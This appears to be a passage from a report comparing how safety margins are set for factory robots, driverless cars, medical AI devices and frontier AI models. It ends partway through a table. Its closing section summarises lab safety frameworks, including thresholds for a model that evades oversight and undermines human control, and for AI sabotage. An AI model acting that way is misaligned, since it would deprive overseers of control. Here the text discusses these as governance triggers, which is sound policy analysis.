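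Muttray and colleagues found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, none of them from the first press on a spot. They concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people, though not necessarily for sick ones. However, they stopped pressing at each volunteer's own pain threshold, and a sensitive worker clamped at the ISO limit could experience a pressure several times higher than their own threshold.

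Some researchers think the pain limits are too cautious. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain begins, and ask whether the limits justify the expected loss of productivity. In the spring model, tripling the force limit would let the robot in the earlier example move at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, but it would then hit with nine times the energy, 4.5 joules instead of 0.5. Only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people, which is very little evidence for raising the limits that much.

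Han and colleagues went further and pressed on their 40 volunteers until they could bear no more pain. The average force at that point ranged from 90 N to 430 N depending on the part of the body, compared with 24 N to 107 N at the onset of pain. A few men had reddened skin or bruises, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues reported no skin or blood-vessel reactions of grade 3 or above on their scale, but two of their photo captions record some. They argue that limits based on bearable pain would raise productivity at little extra risk.

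Their experiment only weakly supports that. All the volunteers were healthy men in their twenties, and each could end the test at will, which a worker trapped against a table can't. The plunger also pressed slowly, so the results provide little evidence about blows. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which 37 young men took pendulum blows of up to 2 m/s on the upper arm and thigh. The only visible effect was reddened skin in two cases, but the tests stopped when pain began, so they don't show what a higher limit would do. None of these studies measured how much more a robot would produce under a higher limit, or counted injuries in a working factory before and after it raised a limit.

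Factories can also make robots faster without changing the limits. After hearing Muttray and colleagues' early results, some companies rounded off the edges of their robots' tools. A rounded tool spreads the same force over more skin, so the robot can press harder before it reaches the pressure limit. New limits may follow anyway. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists an ISO standard on contact thresholds that the committee began in June 2025.

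### Robots that fall over

When something goes wrong with a fixed arm, the safety system can cut the arm's power, and brakes hold the joints where they are. A two-legged robot without power falls over. A robot 1.7 m tall could land on someone standing 1.7 m from its feet, well beyond the 1.19 m in the earlier calculation. To stop safely, it may have to kneel or sit down first, which takes time, power and software that still works. The software that keeps the robot balanced therefore becomes part of its safety system.

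ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in 2028. By mid-2026 the committee was consulting on a draft, which covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, and excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part, on integrating these robots into real applications, is still to come.

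Until then, an integrator has no agreed formula for how far away people should stand from a walking robot. Existing standards for robot cells and driverless trucks don't properly cover falls or loss of balance, as Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* points out. The former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI has already filed a lawsuit over the safety of humanoids. According to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, companies that use humanoids currently have to bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. The employer, who usually knows least about how the robot balances, therefore has to decide how close people may get to it.

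## Who decides how assertively a driverless car drives?

The people around driverless cars never agreed to share space with a robot, and no published table sets how close the cars may come to them. In the United States, the company that writes the driving software makes most of the choices about how assertively a car drives, such as how big a gap to leave, how hard to brake for an obstacle that may not be real, and how long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian.

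### What regulators check

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how software drives. NHTSA mostly acts once vehicles are on the road. It investigates them and can press for a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update.

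This system depends on companies reporting what went wrong. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2025 it loosened that requirement, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also let American-built vehicles into an exemption programme that had covered only imports, and announced plans to rewrite standards designed for vehicles with human drivers, with proposals due in 2026. These changes make it easier to put a car without a steering wheel on the road, but they don't address how closely it may pass a cyclist.

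Some states also require permits. In California, a company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded its service in November 2025, it sent the commission the DMV's approval letter and a map of where its cars would operate. So the state decides where the cars may go and in what conditions, and the company largely decides how they drive there.

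### The gap to the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, shows how much depends on the company's choices. Like the formula for factory robots, it gives a minimum distance, in this case between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking anyone expects of it. The rear car takes time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

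In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), *a* is 3 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The last column shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Reaction time, ρ | Rear car's braking, b_min | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 63 m | 1,100 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 41 m | 1,600 |
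| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |

Changing two assumptions cuts the gap by more than 60% and more than doubles the traffic the lane can carry. The shorter gap doesn't reduce safety if the company has installed a faster computer and better brakes. But if the company has only made its assumptions more optimistic, it has reduced the safety margin, and a 24 m gap would be 19 m too short on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

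An industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not set numerical values for them, so in practice the company chooses the values unless a regulator does.

### Uber's one-second delay

In 2018, Uber was testing driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate.

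Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the one-second delay, the car braked up to those limits only if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

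The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited a second, and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

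Besides the one-second delay, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. The speeds the car recorded imply that braking at the full 7 m/s² as soon as the software registered the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. With the limit on build-up, the car would have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph even without the delay. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

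Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count doesn't show how many of those 25 followed an unnecessary stop. Uber also faced commercial pressure. Streetsblog USA (2018) relayed reports that the company was rushing to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year, and that it had tuned the system to be less sensitive to unidentified objects.

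The delay was defensible only if the operator reliably made up for it, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber reversed much of the design. It had its cars brake as hard as its limits allowed even when they couldn't avoid a collision, and it left Volvo's emergency braking on.

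### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla defined its relaxation much more precisely. In October 2020 it sent a software update to a small group of customers testing Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes under human supervision. The update let cars roll through all-way stops, where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this, including that the driver had switched the feature on, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

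Many human drivers do much the same at an empty junction. But a car that detects no pedestrians may have missed one, and a complete stop gives it more time to detect them. Tesla's conditions let the car skip the complete stop whenever its sensors showed a clear road, so they didn't protect against sensor errors.

NHTSA officials met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and Tesla decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the feature. The recall report records the conditions and the meetings, but not who at Tesla had approved the feature 15 months earlier. A year later, according to Fortune (2023), Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software, partly because they didn't always stop completely or obey speed limits.

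Tesla has continued to offer faster driving, introducing a profile called Mad Max in October 2025 that drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas over reports of cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 新浪网, summarises the investigation.

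When a driver selects a driving profile, Tesla can say that the driver is responsible for the result. It can't say that about its robotaxis, because their passengers don't drive. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. The petition includes only three videos and alleges no crashes, so it is weak evidence about the whole fleet. But if the allegation is true, only Tesla could have chosen those speeds.

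### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo gave two reasons for making its cars more assertive in 2025. David Margines, its director of product management, said engineers were trying out more human driving habits so that passengers would arrive a little sooner. The other reason was safety, since assertive drivers are more predictable. Margines said Waymo's data showed the cars had become safer, although SFist (2025) had not seen the data.

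By December, Waymo was describing the style as "confidently assertive". Another product manager, Chris Ludwick, said in the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that passive cars become disruptive. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it. A radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), added reports of abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. People outside Waymo can't tell from the phrase "confidently assertive" how much smaller the gaps became.

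Waymo's repairs are much better documented than its decision to drive more assertively. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

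Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Its Safety Board then reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and on 2 December decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

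Waymo did not attribute the fault to its push for assertive driving. But the older features were also meant to keep the cars from getting in the way, which was the aim Ludwick described. After an update to one part of the software, those features reduced the safety margin around school buses, probably without anyone at Waymo having decided that they should.

Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was in place, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles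 also passed the bus illegally.

### California overrules Waymo on freeways

Waymo's committees also decided when its cars could return to freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, and the Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

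The return came too early, and Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, though none caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban driverless freeway trips. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

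California could act quickly because Waymo needed the state's permission to operate. NHTSA has no such permit to withdraw, and it began its inquiry into the school-bus fix almost a year after Waymo finished installing it.

### What the crash data can show

Waymo answers its critics by citing crash rates. According to Potter, it claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. In an earlier study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Another earlier study, with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million miles and found two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

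Waymo has an interest in these results, but the differences are large and are good evidence that its cars have been safer than human drivers overall. They are much weaker evidence about assertive driving, because both earlier studies used miles driven before the change, and later totals mix old miles with new ones. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles with 90% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, then 30 million miles in a new style with only 70% fewer. Its injury rate has tripled, but the combined reduction falls only from 90% to about 85%.

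Crash rates can also fail to reflect a shrinking safety margin. A car adds nothing to the crash count when it passes a school bus while no child is crossing or drives through an empty construction zone.

### Is too much caution dangerous?

Waymo is right that caution can cause crashes. A car that brakes for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and one that hesitates at a junction is hard for other drivers to predict. Some assertive habits, such as edging forward to show that the car is about to turn, could make the car easier to predict without bringing it much closer to anyone. But accelerating the moment a pedestrian has cleared the bumper saves a second or so and leaves less room if the pedestrian stumbles or turns back.

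The threshold rule for chatbot filters also shows how far the risk of rear-end crashes can justify braking less readily. Suppose that one unnecessary hard stop in 100 causes a rear-end crash, and that hitting a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as a rear-end crash. If a rear-end crash counts as 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary stop causes 0.01 units on average and hitting a pedestrian causes 50, so the car should brake whenever the chance of a real pedestrian is above about 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but rear-end crashes would have to be far more common or more serious to justify ignoring a 1% chance. A company that sets its threshold much higher than this mostly gains comfort and speed, not safety.

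Caution also matters before a hazard appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo's argument about predictability is weak here, because a car that slows down near a school at drop-off time is unlikely to confuse anyone.

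Waymo could test its case by publishing rates of crashes and hard braking, and distances to pedestrians, for the software releases before and after the change, on the same streets and times of day. If assertive driving is safer, rear-end crashes should fall without a rise in close passes.

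## Who sets the errors a medical AI device may make?

A company usually needs permission to sell software that diagnoses disease, whereas it can make its driverless cars drive more boldly without asking the federal government first. The manufacturer of a medical device decides how often the device may be wrong and gathers evidence that it is wrong no more often than that. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then accepts or refuses the result. In Europe, this is usually done by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check devices.

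### What the manufacturer has to show

Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires a company's top management to set the policy on which risks are acceptable. Staff then list the ways the device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the results with the company's criteria. To reduce a risk, they must try a safer design first, then protective features such as alarms, and only then warnings. The company records all of this in a risk management file.

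The standard sets no numerical limits on risk, so two companies could apply it faithfully to the same device and accept different risks. A company may even accept a risk that fails its own criteria if it can't practicably reduce the risk further and can show that the medical benefits outweigh it.

European law adds a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike Britain's ALARP test, this duty makes no exception for measures that cost far too much. It is clear enough for a sharp edge or a loose wire, but less helpful for a cancer detector, whose manufacturer still has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies one extra detected cancer is worth. The notified body checks that reasoning, but the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

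The FDA asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. In principle, a very useful device could pass with a risk that its maker could have reduced further. In practice, less of this avoidable risk remains, because the FDA can attach conditions such as extra testing, training and warnings.

### One approval: IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic photograph a patient's eyes and get a result within seconds, without a doctor reading the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

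*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote. An outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the study ended. Both the software and the experts produced usable results for 819 participants.

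IDx-DR had to catch at least 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of patients without it (specificity). It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

Despite these minimums, the trial only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5% to succeed. Only 198 of the 819 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is therefore good evidence that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%.

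The company and the regulator set the figures together. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff and colleagues designed it with the FDA's input on the endpoints and statistics. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the 85% and 82.5% to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Neither the paper nor the summary derives them from an estimate of how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral. According to the summary, the application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

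The table shows what the percentages would mean for 10,000 patients if 20% had the disease. That share is close to the 19.4% found among trial participants who were not specifically recruited for high blood sugar.

| | Missed cases | False referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results (87.2% and 90.7%) | 256 | 744 |
| Stated minimums (85% and 82.5%) | 300 | 1,400 |
| Levels the trial had to rule out (75% and 77.5%) | 500 | 1,800 |

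The figures exclude the roughly 4% of patients whose photographs were too poor to produce a result. According to the device's label, these patients should see an eye specialist.

The FDA considered the errors tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case. A false referral leads only to an eye exam, which the patient should have every year anyway. IDx-DR also detected every participant with the more severe grades of retinopathy, although it missed 3 of the 19 people whose detailed scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

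IDx-DR compares even more favourably with existing care. If half of the 10,000 patients skip their eye exams, about 1,000 of the 2,000 cases go unexamined. Specialists miss cases too, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 33% to 73% of cases. The argument for the device is strong for people who would otherwise have no exam, but weaker if a clinic uses it to replace good specialist exams that its patients already attend.

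### Inheriting an older device's margin

Later devices can take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Nearly all AI devices in the United States have come through this route, which doesn't require a new trial on patients. The older device's error rates become the standard for the new one, and nobody has to justify them again.

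According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in 2022 because it was equivalent to an earlier one. The company tested the new version on data from the original trial, where it had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the same patients is a fair way to compare two versions, but it provides little evidence about patients unlike those at the original 10 clinics.

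Small losses could also add up. If each new device were allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five generations could lower sensitivity from 87% to 77% without anyone approving a ten-point drop. The older device may not use AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back to devices without AI.

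Preset goals can also be relaxed. According to Innolitics, one later retinopathy device fell slightly short of its specificity goal with two images per eye. The device's published summary said this "does not involve any risks" because high sensitivity meant that diseased patients would not be missed. The trade-off may be reasonable, but extra referrals still take up patients' time and specialists' appointments.

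In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). There were 182 recalls in total, involving 60 devices (6.3%), and diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

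*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), a second study, found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

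Recalls are an imperfect measure of error because a company recalls a device only for faults that somebody notices. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Publicly traded companies may also have more customers to report faults. To catch failures sooner, Lee and colleagues propose requiring trials before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

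### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their software on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve such changes before the company makes them. IDx's 2018 application already included something similar but simpler, a protocol specifying how large a change to the algorithm would require a new submission.

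FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

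The guidance's examples are hypothetical. The one closest to a change of threshold is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants fewer false alarms and, under the plan, may release a retrained version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original device catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. In 1,000 episodes, the original would miss 100 and an updated version could miss up to 120. So the plan may permit a slightly less sensitive detector as well as a better one. A less sensitive detector could still be good for patients if it gives fewer false alarms, because nurses who hear constant false alarms may start to ignore real ones. The maker has to compare each update with the original device, so sensitivity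 can't drop another two points every time.

The maker would need to submit a new application to advertise that the same monitor could predict instability before it began. In another example, a plan lets a skin-lesion tool for doctors run on more smartphones if their cameras meet a set specification. The maker would have to apply again to offer the tool directly to patients or use heat-sensing cameras. A planned change also needs a new application if the maker departs from the agreed tests, for example by judging the results against a different reference standard.

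This is better than leaving updates to the company's discretion, because the company has to commit to a limit before it knows the results. It is less certain how much outsiders can learn. The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, recommends that public summaries include the planned changes and the performance they must reach, but companies may withhold trade secrets.

### Insulin pumps let patients choose

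People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down. An automated insulin pump reads glucose from a sensor under the skin and adjusts the dose every few minutes. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, while too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and treat anything below 54 as a serious low.

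The safety margin in a pump's glucose target is therefore the difference between the target and 70. The table shows the lowest target a user can select on each system.

| System | FDA decision | Lowest target | Distance above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | 2016 | 120 mg/dL | 50 |
| Control-IQ | 2019 | 112.5 mg/dL (bottom of a range) | 42.5 |
| Omnipod 5 | 2022 | 110 mg/dL | 40 |
| MiniMed 780G | 2023 | 100 mg/dL | 30 |
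| twiist with Tidepool Loop | 2024 | 87 mg/dL | 17 |
| CamAPS FX | 2024 | 80 mg/dL | 10 |

The manufacturer proposes the lowest setting, the FDA accepts it, and patients choose a target at or above it, usually with a doctor's advice. Patients using the 670G had almost no choice, because its target was fixed at 120 except for a temporary setting of 150 for exercise. Some patients built their own systems from existing pumps and sensors rather than wait for companies to offer something better. Tidepool Loop grew out of the app used in one of these systems.

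The early trials suggested that automation could reduce both highs and lows. Bergenstal and colleagues (2016) followed 124 people using the 670G for three months. Time between 70 and 180 rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, and time at or below 70 fell from 5.9% to 3.3%, but the study had no control group. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without the automation. After six months, the Control-IQ group spent 11 percentage points more time in range than the other group, which is 2.6 hours a day, and about 13 minutes a day less below 70.

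Lower targets did not reverse this. In a trial of the 780G with targets of 100 or 120, Carlson and colleagues (2022) found that time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5% and time below 70 fell from 3.3% to 2.3%. This trial also had no control group and compared the system with participants' earlier treatment, so it can't show how many lows the same system would have caused at a higher target.

Forlenza and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 37,640 people using the Omnipod 5 in everyday life. Those with an average glucose target of 110 mg/dL typically spent 68.8% of their time in range, compared with 61.3% at a target of 120 and 53.6% at 130 to 150. Typical time below 70 mg/dL was under 1.13% in every group. But users chose their own targets, and people prone to dangerous lows probably chose higher targets, so the comparison may make lower ones look safer than they are.

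Letting patients choose is easier to justify here than in most of the cases in this report. An adult who selects a target of 87 gets the benefit of the smaller safety margin and bears most of the risk. Unlike a pedestrian, who can't adjust a robotaxi, the patient can also raise the target again after a bad night.

### The FDA steps back from some software

On 6 January 2026 the FDA narrowed its oversight of two kinds of product. One is clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals. Congress had already exempted such software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. Two of the conditions, which IDx-DR would fail, are that the software must not analyse medical images and that the professional must be able to review the basis of its advice independently.

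In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, was a regulated device. It was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Under the new guidance, the FDA will not enforce device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA still says this software fails the legal test, so the agency could resume enforcement later.

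The guidance treats some risk scores the same way. Software doesn't need FDA review to predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does need review if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance doesn't define the cutoff between those cases.

The other change lets wellness products such as watches and other wearables estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without review, as long as they don't pierce the skin, make no medical claims and meet several other conditions. Six months earlier, the FDA had warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unapproved medical device.

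Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the changes would promote innovation and give companies and investors predictability. In Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, he argues that doctors should choose from a competitive market and that the FDA's old approval model doesn't suit software that keeps improving. There was also a legal case for relaxing oversight, since some lawyers thought the 2022 guidance went beyond what Congress had authorised. An industry representative told Fierce Healthcare, in *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*, that companies had long been confused about the boundary between wellness and medicine.

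Critics objected that the FDA issued the changes without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules and thought the agency had sometimes been too cautious, still questioned whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They were particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody had properly validated. The law firm Covington was less concerned, arguing in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA had kept many of its existing policies and that the changes were not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

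Much software still needs review, as Covington rightly says. But for products that no longer do, the manufacturer can now judge for itself whether only one option is clinically appropriate and how often its software may be wrong, without a regulator examining a trial first. A competitive market will correct bad choices only if doctors can see the errors, and a doctor who follows a wrong risk score may never learn that it was wrong.

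The condition about independent review is especially hard to apply to chatbots. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a language model can't meet it, because the model's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how it reached its answer. Doctors are using such tools anyway. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, and that much of this use involved consumer tools that no regulator had checked as medical devices. Makary showed little interest in policing tools that only provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*.

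The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper would rate them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and the advice in them varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

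## Who inside an AI lab can approve or stop a model?

At the largest AI labs, the company's own executives largely decide whether a model's errors are acceptable, under a policy the company wrote. The maker of a new diagnostic device, by contrast, usually has to persuade someone outside the company. The labs' policies, known as safety frameworks, set out which abilities in a model call for stronger safeguards and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. They cover only the gravest dangers. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

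### Levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier. In biology, such a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must protect a High model from theft while developing it and have safeguards in place before releasing it.

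A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing such a model, even if it never plans to release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. The first two cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

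Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that could appear earlier. There are two so far:

- A model reaches the weapons level if it creates a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.
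- A model reaches the "stealth and situational awareness" level if it understands its own circumstances and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

Google assesses a model's residual risk at either a tracked or a critical level. Only a critical level also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough.

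Each lab chooses its own levels, and the choices differ. The table shows when each lab would conclude that AI had begun to transform AI research.

| | What triggers the level | What the lab plans to do |
|---|---|---|
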